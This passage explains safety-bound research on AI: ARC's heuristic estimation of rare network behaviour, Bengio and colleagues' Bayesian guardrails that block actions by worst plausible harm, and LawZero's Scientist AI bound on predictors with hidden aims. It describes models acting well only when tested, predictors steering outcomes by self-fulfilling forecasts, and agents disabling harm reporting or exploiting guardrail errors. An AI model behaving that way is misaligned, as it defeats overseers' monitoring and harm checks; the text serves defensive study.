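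These estimates also differ from test results. Suppose a program takes $n$ bits as input, a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs that someone has tried. A tester would estimate the average as 1. ARC's method would give

$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

which counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the crude estimate for the rest. If the program really does always output 1, someone has to supply the reason before the estimate changes. This seems perverse for an ordinary program, but it is useful for a model that may be behaving well because it recognises a test. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), the starting assumption is that a network performs as badly as one with random weights. Good test results don't lower its estimated loss unless an explanation accounts for them.

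The explanation need not make sense to a person. ARC expects it to be a formal object, possibly as large as the network and just as hard to read, that an algorithm can turn into an estimate.

### Trying to beat random sampling

ARC's main intended use is *low-probability estimation*, which means estimating how often a model will do something too rare to appear in tests. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate without waiting for a catastrophe to occur. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, describes how ARC researchers tried such estimation on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the networks' internals beat naive sampling. The best of them, importance sampling, searches for inputs likely to cause the rare event and adjusts the estimate to account for the search.

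In 2025 ARC adopted a clearer standard. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any type of network, a method that analyzes the network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing budget. The method receives an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's description. Averaged over randomly chosen questions about the network, the method's squared error must be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output, where $1/\varepsilon^2$ is the number of samples the budget allows. The questions are random because otherwise the explanation could simply state the answer.

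ARC first met this standard on problems such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In 2026, its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gave a result for networks with random weights. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which each layer feeds the next. The paper's algorithm estimates the network's average output without running it on any input.

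For example, suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Calculus gives the average of its ReLU output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, and the variance as about 0.34. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is again close to a bell curve and the calculation can continue. The algorithm also tracks how neurons vary together and how far their values depart from a bell curve. It discards finer details at each layer because the description would otherwise become unmanageably large.

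For a network with $n$ neurons per layer, sampling to an error of about $\varepsilon$ takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while ARC's algorithm takes at most time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. This result is asymptotic, so for a given number of layers, ARC's algorithm is faster once the network is wide enough, but the theorem doesn't establish how wide. ARC therefore tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its best algorithms beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

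ARC's algorithm did even better on rare events. With $N$ samples, a tester learns almost nothing about events with a probability far below $1/N$. With a similar amount of arithmetic, the algorithm sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than $1/N$ to within 30%. Its advantage is in the number of operations, though, and the unoptimised software often took longer to run than sampling.

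AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the algorithms, notes that they break down as the number of layers grows. One successful entry, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), beat random sampling without explaining anything about the networks. It used the same fixed set of inputs for every network, spread evenly in all directions. Its score, adjusted for the amount of computation used, was 4.2 times better than random sampling's. The method still relies on testing inputs, so a better score doesn't by itself help anyone notice behaviour that tests would miss.

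Trained networks are the main unsolved problem. Random weights keep the values close to bell curves, but training creates structure that can make the details discarded by an estimate important. ARC hopes to update an explanation after every step of training, recording each piece of structure as it appears. One reason to follow training from the start is that cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals only what it does with each input. If training could hide a network's workings in this way, an analysis of the finished weights would fail. ARC concedes that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it to correct an estimate.

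### What an estimate gives up

A verifier's bound may be loose, but if its assumptions hold, the true risk can't exceed it. A heuristic estimate can be far too low without any sign that it is. Further work on the same network may raise or lower the estimate, so a developer has to decide when to stop looking for connections, and one who wants to release the model has a reason to stop as soon as the estimate is low enough.

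ARC has also proved accuracy only on average over random weights, whereas developers choose weights by training. An estimator that is badly wrong for one network in a million would rarely fail on a network picked at random. But a training process that searched ten million networks for the lowest estimated chance of catastrophe would encounter about ten such errors, and would favour any that made a dangerous network look safe. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when training selects for low estimates, which is a much stronger property than accuracy on average.

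A proof also lets people rely on an argument without trusting its source, as with the certificate for the grid controller. ARC doesn't require its explanations to be checkable like this. It argues that the explaining algorithm, which monitors training, may have to report facts that nobody could easily confirm afterwards, such as that the process tried many networks and kept an unusually unlucky one. Under ARC's plan, assurance would come from a theorem that the whole procedure is accurate on average over the randomness in training. The developer would have to trust that the explaining algorithm ran correctly and had access to everything that happened during training.

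## Can Bayesian estimates bound the chance that an action does harm?

The gatekeeper for the power grid checked each action against a single world model, so a mistake in that model could let a dangerous action through. An alternative is to keep many models, weigh them by how well they fit the evidence, and ask what the worst plausible one predicts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to prove two bounds on the probability of harm. Each model, called a *theory*, assigns probabilities to observations, and to harm given an action and its circumstances. A *guardrail* computes the bound just before each action and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

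The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote gives the wrong answer if the member who is right is in the minority. Deferring to the most worried member is safe, but some member may predict disaster from almost any action. The guardrail therefore defers to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

### Three theories about one action

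Suppose the grid controller proposes a setting that nobody has tried, and three theories about it fit the evidence so far.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a blackout | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid will behave as it does at other settings | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The power lines are worn | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| A faulty relay will shut down both lines | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |

The products add up to 0.0229, so the average risk is about 2.3%. An operator who accepts risks of up to 3% would go ahead. But if the relay is faulty, the chance of a blackout is 90%, about 40 times the average.

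A cautious guardrail instead uses the highest risk among the theories it keeps. That risk is 0.9 if the guardrail keeps the faulty-relay theory and 0.05 if it drops that theory. With a limit of 10%, it therefore blocks the action only if it keeps the faulty-relay theory.

Suppose 100 decisions like this arise, each with a different possible fault, and the posteriors are accurate. A guardrail that drops the least likely theory allows all 100 actions, which cause about 2.3 blackouts on average. A guardrail that keeps the theory prevents those blackouts but also blocks about 98 harmless actions. Blocking is worthwhile only if the harm from a blackout is more than about 43 times the benefit of a harmless action. The two theorems have different rules for dropping a theory.

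### A bound for independent data

The bound for independent data has four conditions. The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The set of theories is countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. No two theories predict the same distribution of observations. The true theory $\tau^*$ is in the set, and its prior probability (before any data) is above zero.

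Let $D_t$ be the first $t$ observations and $x$ the proposed action and its circumstances. The guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Then, with probability 1, there is some $N$ such that for every $t \ge N$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D_t) \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tilde\tau, D_t).$$

In the grid example, the faulty relay has the largest product, 0.018, so this rule would report a risk of 0.9.

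The proof starts from a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob, which implies that under these conditions the true theory's posterior tends to 1. Eventually it exceeds every other theory's. From then on, write $p^*$ and $h^*$ for the true theory's posterior and harm probability, and $\tilde p$ and $\tilde h$ for those of $\tilde\tau$. Then

$$p^*\tilde h \;\ge\; \tilde p\,\tilde h \;\ge\; p^*h^*.$$

The left inequality holds because $p^*$ is the largest posterior, and the right one because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product. Dividing by $p^*$ gives $\tilde h \ge h^*$.

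This is an asymptotic guarantee, and the theorem gives no value for $N$. As Bengio and colleagues note, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth over a rival grows on average by a fixed amount per observation. For rare events that amount is tiny. Starting from even odds, it takes about 1,500 observations to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a true failure rate of 1% over a rival rate of 2%. For rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, it takes about 150,000. If the three grid theories disagree only about the untried setting, data from other settings will never change their relative odds. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the theories predict different observations.

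### A bound for any sequence of data

An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent. The other theorem drops that condition and also allows theories that predict the same observations. The operator chooses a tolerated chance of failure $\delta$ and a cut-off $\alpha$ smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time $t$ and for every action,

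$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*, D_t) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D_t).$$

The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. When an observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies that reciprocal by $P_{\text{mix}}(z)/P_{\tau^*}(z)$, where $P_{\text{mix}}$ is the average prediction of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. Since $z$ comes from the true theory, the expected value of this factor is

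$$\sum_z P_{\tau^*}(z)\,\frac{P_{\text{mix}}(z)}{P_{\tau^*}(z)} = \sum_z P_{\text{mix}}(z) \le 1,$$

with the sum over observations that the true theory allows. So the reciprocal never rises on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a positive quantity like this has a chance of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. That is above $\alpha$, so the guardrail always keeps the true theory.

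In the grid example, the guardrail keeps the faulty-relay theory if $\alpha$ is at most 0.02, and the worn-lines theory if $\alpha$ is at most $0.08/0.98$, or about 0.082. Suppose the three theories started out equally likely. An operator who wants 95% confidence needs an $\alpha$ below $0.05 \times 1/3 \approx 0.017$, so the guardrail keeps the faulty-relay theory and blocks the action. At 90% confidence, $\alpha$ can be 0.03. The guardrail then drops the faulty-relay theory, reports a bound of 0.05 and allows the action.

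The confidence level applies to the whole run. If the guardrail drops the true theory, the bound may be wrong for every later action. Unlike the bound for independent data, this one holds from the first observation. The main difficulty is that the operator must choose $\alpha$ without knowing which theory is true, and so without knowing that theory's prior.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had a known list of ten binary digits, and its average payout was the number of places where both that list and a secret list of ten digits had a 1. Payouts varied around this average with a variance of 1. If a payout exceeded a limit, set near the average expected of the best arm, the machine exploded and the episode ended, so the arms with the highest average payouts were also the most likely to cause an explosion.

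There were 1,024 possible secret lists, all equally likely at first, so the agent could compute its posterior exactly. It pulled arms up to 25 times per episode and favoured those with high expected reward, while a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeded a threshold $C$. The experiment ran for 10,000 episodes with each guardrail.

A guardrail given the true theory, which would normally be unknown, prevented nearly all explosions when the threshold $C$ was small. At $C = 0.1$ it allowed many, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of an explosion. Even with a correct bound on the risk of each action, the total risk can therefore be high unless the threshold is set low enough for the number of actions.

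The behavior of the rule for arbitrary sequences depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0, it blocked almost everything, which prevented explosions but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes more. The rule for independent data, whose conditions did not hold here, was about as cautious as the other rule with a low $\alpha$.

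So the experiment doesn't show that a cautious bound beats an average in practice. The theorem's guarantee was also weak at most settings. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - 1{,}024\alpha$, which is negative once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. For larger $\alpha$, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, but mainly on the less dangerous arms. When an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

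### What if none of the theories is true?

Both theorems assume *realizability*, meaning that the guardrail considers the true theory among its candidates. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft from 2026, objects that if this assumption fails, "the bound says nothing". The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against AI-written text, but established statistics supports the objection. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), when none of the candidate theories is true, the posterior generally settles on the one whose predictions are closest to the truth, and more data generally doesn't solve the problem.

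For example, suppose a machine's true failure rate is 3%, but a guardrail allows for only two theories, a rate of 1% and a rate of 10%. In 1,000 uses the machine fails 30 times. If the two theories started out equally likely, the posterior now favours 1% over 10% by about 14 billion to one. The guardrail drops the 10% theory and reports a risk of 1%, a third of the true figure, and further data will only increase the posterior probability of the 1% theory.

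Bengio and colleagues point out that part of their result still holds, since the posterior concentrates on the closest theories. But the harm bound then limits only the risk under those theories, which may be lower than the real risk. The posterior may also never settle. In an example from their appendix, a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two theories, that it is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. If the biases are 60%, a typical lead of 100 for one side after 10,000 tosses gives odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to one in favour of one of these wrong theories. Later tosses will keep reversing the odds forever.

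The draft also argues that checking realizability is circular, because it would mean showing that the system's world model is adequate, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. This overstates the problem for mistakes that show up in the data. If the machine's failure rate were 1%, the chance of 30 or more failures in 1,000 uses would be less than one in a million, so if that many occurred, a simple check would reveal that something was wrong. The argument is much stronger for actions that nobody has tried. If the guardrail did not account for a faulty relay, no check on the grid's past behaviour would reveal the omission.

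Statisticians can partly remedy this by giving the data less weight, raising each theory's likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the odds of 14 billion to one shrink to about 10 to one. The guardrail would then keep the 10% theory for any $\alpha$ up to about 0.09 and report a risk of 10%, above the true 3%. In the experiments in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), a method of this kind did much better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was wrong, and hardly worse when it was right. But this remedy helps a guardrail only if the set includes a theory whose estimate of the risk is at least as high as the true risk.

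The 2026 paper on an honest predictor by Bengio and colleagues comes closest to a reply to the draft. It still assumes realizability, meaning that some theory in the set it considers is correct. This is plausible because the set allows theories of unlimited length, written in natural language, mathematics and computer code, and people can express every known scientific theory in this way.

However, a set that broad makes the bound more cautious. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a plan by Bengio from February 2024, suggested a prior that halves with every extra bit in a theory's description. If the true theory takes 100 bits, about as much as a dozen characters of text, its prior is at most about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must then be below $4 \times 10^{-32}$. Any well-supported theory can be altered by adding an exception under which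 the proposed action causes a disaster. If the exception takes 50 more bits, the altered theory is about $10^{15}$ times less probable than the original, and data from before the action can't count against the exception. With $\alpha$ this small, the guardrail would still keep the altered theory and block the action.

Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution as an open problem. They also hope to derive bounds from partial theories, which describe only what matters to one decision, so the set of theories wouldn't have to include a correct model of everything. Some learning theorists have tried to weaken the realizability assumption itself.

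The requirement that the set be countable is easier to meet. The theorems do not apply directly to failure rates, because there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1. But computer programs of finite length are countable, and a guardrail could round failure rates to the nearest tenth of a percent. If the true rate were 3.04%, the closest theory would be 3.0%, which is off by only 0.04 percentage points.

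### What counts as harm?

Each theory must give a probability of harm, so harm has to be an event that either happens or doesn't. Bengio would describe the harm in ordinary language, perhaps drawing on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and let the posterior cover every plausible interpretation, so developers would not need to write an exact definition. A cautious guardrail would then block an action that counts as harmful under any interpretation it keeps.

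Some interpretations of harm conflict. ARIA compares an action with doing nothing, which is a counterfactual account of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts this kind of account with a causal one. Suppose a controller causes a blackout a moment before a storm would have caused the same one. The controller has done harm only on the causal account. A guardrail that keeps both interpretations blocks the action, which further reduces usefulness.

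We can't use data to distinguish harm from recorded harm while the records are accurate. For example, if one theory predicts blackouts and another predicts reports of blackouts, the ratio of their posteriors stays the same as long as every blackout is reported. An agent that disabled the reporting system would look safe under the theory about reports. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the records first fail. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

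Developers still have to choose the harm well. Bengio and colleagues (2026) write that a choice that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that their safety argument doesn't need a perfect choice.

### Approximating the posterior

The theorems also assume that someone can compute the posterior. This was easy for the bandit's 1,024 theories, but nobody can do it for theories about the world. In an Alignment Forum post introducing the paper, a co-author agreed that obtaining such a "Bayesian oracle" is the hard part. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

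Bengio plans to approximate the Bayesian posterior with a neural network that generates theories about as often as the exact posterior would. In August 2024, he wrote in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that this method needs "only" asymptotic computing power, not asymptotic data. An operator could also use more computing power for a difficult decision, to sample more theories before acting.

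The network would have to find the dangerous theories quickly. If it sampled from the posterior in the grid example, the faulty relay would come up only once in 50 attempts. Bengio proposes to sample theories on the supposition that the action has done harm. By Bayes' rule, the faulty relay would then come up in

$$\frac{0.0180}{0.0229} \approx 79\%$$

of samples. Only new data, perhaps from inspecting the relay, could then lower the cautious bound of 0.9.

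### Why missed theories are dangerous

Bengio describes three kinds of error the network can make. It may give slightly wrong probabilities to the right theories, which developers can estimate from the training error and cover with a margin. It may include theories that the exact posterior would rule out, which makes the guardrail too cautious. Or it may miss a theory that deserves a high probability, which can make the guardrail confidently wrong. If the network missed the faulty relay in the grid example, the estimated average risk would fall from 2.3% to 0.5% and the cautious bound from 0.9 to 0.05.

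Missed theories are also hard to discover, because the network learns by checking the theories it generates against the data, and it almost never generates a theory it considers very improbable. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) studies this problem in generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects step by step and aim to produce each one with probability proportional to its score. A network that reaches an object with probability $\varepsilon$ needs about $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to find it. An object that requires three unlikely steps, each with a 1% chance, would take about a million attempts.

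The paper's remedy is to train several networks that miss different objects. If each of four networks independently missed one theory in ten, all four would miss only one theory in 10,000. But networks trained on the same score can end up finding the same objects even from different starting points, so the method has to make them differ. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) instead trains networks in sequence, directing each new one towards objects the earlier ones missed.

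Bengio suggests similar exploration and would also have the network consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have also missed. This would help with a known type of relay fault, but less with an action that is dangerous for a reason nobody has thought of yet.

Current systems are poor at predicting harm. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which a language model predicts the consequences of an agent's next action. Predictors missed many of the risky cases even when their overall accuracy was fairly high, which was possible because most cases were harmless. They did worse when predicting further ahead. The guardrails used single predictions rather than approximate posteriors, so these results don't test the theorems.

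Letting the predictions block actions raised the safety scores of all four agents on digital tasks by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose for one model and fell for the other three. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so accurate predictions can't explain all of the gains.

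Even a much better predictor would make some errors, and an agent might learn to look for them. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin. If the network's estimates are within 0.01 of the exact posterior, a guardrail that limits the probability of harm to 0.05 should block any action with an estimate above 0.04. They leave measuring that error to future work, and expect it to be small on most queries rather than all. An agent that searched for actions with low estimated risk would tend to find the exceptions. The errors would be more dangerous if the predictor itself tended to underestimate harm in a coordinated way. A separate theorem in the same paper addresses whether training could produce such a predictor.

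## Can training be shown not to give a predictor aims of its own?

A guardrail that relies on a neural network's estimates of harm would fail if the network had an aim of its own and underestimated harm whenever that served the aim. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a certain kind of training is extremely unlikely to produce such a network. The paper sets out the theory behind *Scientist AI*, a design from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025. The design's central component is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a mixture of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ability to act on the world). Scientist AI is meant to have a great deal of intelligence but little of the other two.

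LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces unwanted goals in today's models to the way developers train them, first to imitate human writing and then to win people's approval. A system that only predicts could also acquire the aim of making its predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil footballer who predicts that his team will lose at the World Cup. He can make his prediction accurate by playing badly.

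### Separating claims from facts

Before training, software rewrites the raw data into two kinds of record. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, which records who said something, where and when, but not whether it is true. For example, a claim from a Flat Earth website is recorded only as something the website said.

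Suppose a contractor writes "relay sound" in 95% of inspection reports whatever the state of the relay, while direct measurements show that 30% of relays are faulty. A model that imitates reports would write "relay sound" for a new relay 95% of the time. The Predictor should assign 95% probability to the contractor reporting that the relay is sound, but only 70% to the relay being sound.

Most subjects have few direct measurements and many opinions. So whenever the Predictor learns from someone's claim, training also makes it estimate whether the claim is true, as part of explaining why the person made it. A second model, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might help with the explanation, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities too. A single cause, such as a faulty relay, can explain many separate reports. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn about the world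 from such explanations, rather than about what people say. They call this an assumption that developers should test.

### Training without regard to consequences

The training objective is zero only when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. No part of training may reward or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. This rule is strict enough that a company would break it by testing two versions on its customers and keeping the one that made them happier. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and records of those effects may enter the dataset for a later training run.

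Bengio and colleagues turn this rule into a mathematical property called *consequence-invariance*. Let $\sigma$ be a reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. A predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x),$$

where $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to $y$ if $x$ is true. In other words, it can't favour one future over another that differs only by such a reshuffling. The exact posterior has this property, because the reshuffling changes neither the prior nor the data. A half-trained network almost certainly lacks it, since its errors will be lopsided. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike.

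The paper illustrates the property with a random walk. A token on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. Its chance of moving right equals the probability the predictor announces, limited to the range 1/4 to 3/4, so any announcement in that range comes true. A predictor with the aim of getting the token to position 5 could announce 3/4 when the token was left of 5 and 1/4 when it was right of 5, and its forecasts would be perfectly accurate.

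Swapping left and right is a permitted reshuffling here, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z)$$

at every position $z$. At 0, this forces the answer to be 1/2, whereas steering towards 5 requires 3/4. At 3 and $-3$ the two answers must add up to 1, but the steering predictor announces 3/4 at both.

This property does not rule out all steering. A predictor that always pushed the token towards 0 would satisfy it, because 0 is its own mirror image. So would one that pushed the token towards 5 from the right half of the line and towards $-5$ from the left half, even if both places were harmful. If the token instead moves around a ring from a random starting point, all positions are equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one. How much the property protects against steering in the real world depends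 on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's queries can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

Critics of an earlier version of Scientist AI objected that a system which ignored the effects of its own predictions would predict badly. The 2026 design looks for an answer that stays correct after its release. Suppose that a published forecast $q$ of a power shortage makes people save electricity, so that the chance of a shortage becomes $0.6 - 0.5q$. A forecast of 0.4 stays correct, since $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. In the random walk, many answers would stay correct. Ordinary code around the Predictor, which LawZero calls the *scaffold*, chooses among them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm.

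### Safety in the limit

The scaffold also contains the guardrail. The designers choose a harmful event $H$, and before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how likely $H$ is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

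The paper measures the added risk in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, an invented figure, then releasing it would add

$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 3.7.$$

The scaffold withholds any answer whose added log-odds reach a chosen limit. Let $a(Q)$ be the total log-odds that a predictor $Q$ adds over its whole guarded deployment, compared with never answering. The paper calls $Q$ *dangerous* if $a(Q)$ exceeds a second limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$.

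An appendix gives the simpler of the paper's two safety results. Let $Q_t$ be the Predictor after $t$ steps of training and $P_n$ the exact posterior. If $Q_t$ approaches $P_n$, its guarded behaviour approaches that of the posterior, and

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} a(Q_t) = a(P_n) \le A_{\text{safe}}.$$

This guarantee is asymptotic and depends on two main assumptions. Bengio and colleagues assume that training converges to the posterior on the queries that users will ask, and that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail (the inequality on the right).

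Limiting the risk from each answer doesn't guarantee that the inequality holds, because small risks can add up, as they did with the exploding bandit. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, an initial probability of one in a million would rise to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole deployment but leave the details to later work.

The definition of danger is also weak because it uses the posterior's own estimate of $a(Q)$. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a predictor may match the posterior perfectly, and so count as safe, but still cause the harm.

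### A bound at every step

Training always stops short of the limit, so the paper's main theorem bounds the chance of having a dangerous predictor at any given step. It sorts predictors into narrow bands by loss, which is their score on the training objective. Within each band, some fraction of the predictors that random starting weights would produce are dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such fraction in any band. Training may raise the fraction within a band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which it does so. At every step $t$,

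$$P(Q_t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. The predictor must be in some band $B$ at step $t$, and within any band the chance that it is dangerous is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. Therefore

$$\sum_B P(Q_t \in B)\,P(\text{dangerous} \mid Q_t \in B) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B P(Q_t \in B) = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}.$$

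Nearly all networks with random weights predict very badly and couldn't carry out a plan, so their harmlessness is poor evidence about a trained network. The bands make the comparison fairer because, within each band, the theorem compares a trained network with random ones that happen to predict equally well.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the two factors. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and training makes such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the bound is

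$$1{,}000 \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-6},$$

or one in a million. If training can make them a billion times more common, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability and therefore useless. The theorem is equally valid in both cases.

The bound also applies to each training step separately. A developer who saved 1,000 versions during training and picked one after comparing them would have to multiply the bound by 1,000, so a bound of one in a million would become one in a thousand.

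Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers any harmful goal that a network with random weights could achieve only by incredible luck, and he called the remaining chance astronomically small. But the theorem doesn't give a value for either factor, and according to the paper, nobody can compute them directly in practice. His estimate therefore rests on informal arguments that both are small.

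### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. The paper imagines the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users. If harming each user takes 100 turns that the guardrail wrongly approves, the Predictor has to make 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

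$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The number is extremely sensitive to that assumption. A network that underestimates the effect of slow emotional pressure may make the same mistake on all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors had this flaw, it alone would make 1% of them dangerous.

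Another appendix replaces independence with geometry. Picture the predictors in one band as points on a sphere around the posterior, all equally wrong but in different directions. Suppose there are 1,000 directions, ten of which matter to $H$, and a predictor is dangerous if at least 10% of its squared error lies in those ten. On average only 1% does. If the points are spread evenly, the dangerous fraction is at most

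$$\exp\left[-\frac{1000}{2}\left(0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.99}\right)\right] \approx 4 \times 10^{-32}.$$

In a real network the points may not be spread evenly. If the training objective barely penalises errors in the ten harmful directions, predictors with the same loss can make much larger errors in those directions. If those directions accounted for 10% of the squared error on average instead of 1%, more than 40% of the predictors in a simple model of this kind would be dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its estimate can fail in this way, and requires training to include plenty of questions about harm so that errors on them affect the loss. Nobody has shown that this makes dangerous predictors rare in a large network.

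In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argued that predictors with aims of their own make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. Even if that is true, training can still tend toward that part of the space.

### Would training favour them?

Consequence-invariance is meant to support the belief that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, because training that ignores consequences doesn't directly favor a predictor that brings $H$ about. The proof of the bound doesn't use consequence-invariance.

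Training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident, because it responds to features such as the slope and curvature of the loss, and dangerous predictors may happen to share some of them. Bengio and colleagues expect the resulting increase in their probability to depend on the small number of directions that matter to $H$, rather than on the huge number in which predictors can differ. In the sphere example, ten harmful directions might raise the bound by a factor of around $e^{10}$, or 22,000, to about $10^{-27}$. They haven't proved that the increase stays this small.

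The evidence on random noise is also incomplete. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that injecting noise into training helps make the guarantees possible. In the paper, he and his colleagues say only that noise may reduce $C_{\text{bad}}$, and that its effect needs further theory and experiments.

The paper proposes that developers try to refute the assumptions by training many predictors from different random starts and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. If they found many in a band of random predictors, $R_{\text{shell}}$ could not be small. They could also check whether slopes or curvature help identify dangerous predictors among those with equal loss. If so, that would suggest a large $C_{\text{bad}}$.

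Finding no dangerous predictors would be much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, supporting an $R_{\text{shell}}$ of one in a billion would take about three billion random predictors from each band, none of them dangerous. Nobody could collect such a sample, because random weights that predict as well as a trained network are far too rare.

### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

A common worry is that a trained network may develop an inner goal that its training objective never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal matters only if it changes the Predictor's answers. To cause serious harm, it would have to produce many coordinated departures from the posterior. The training objective penalises such departures, and the bound covers them whatever their cause.

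This reply is correct about what the bound covers, but it doesn't make the bound small. An inner goal is a single mechanism that could produce thousands of coordinated errors, so counting them as separate coincidences would be misleading.

A network may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by making the Predictor reason through written statements and give each one a probability. If the Predictor relies on the statement that a relay is faulty, an auditor can read that statement. An explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might contain knowledge it can't express in words.

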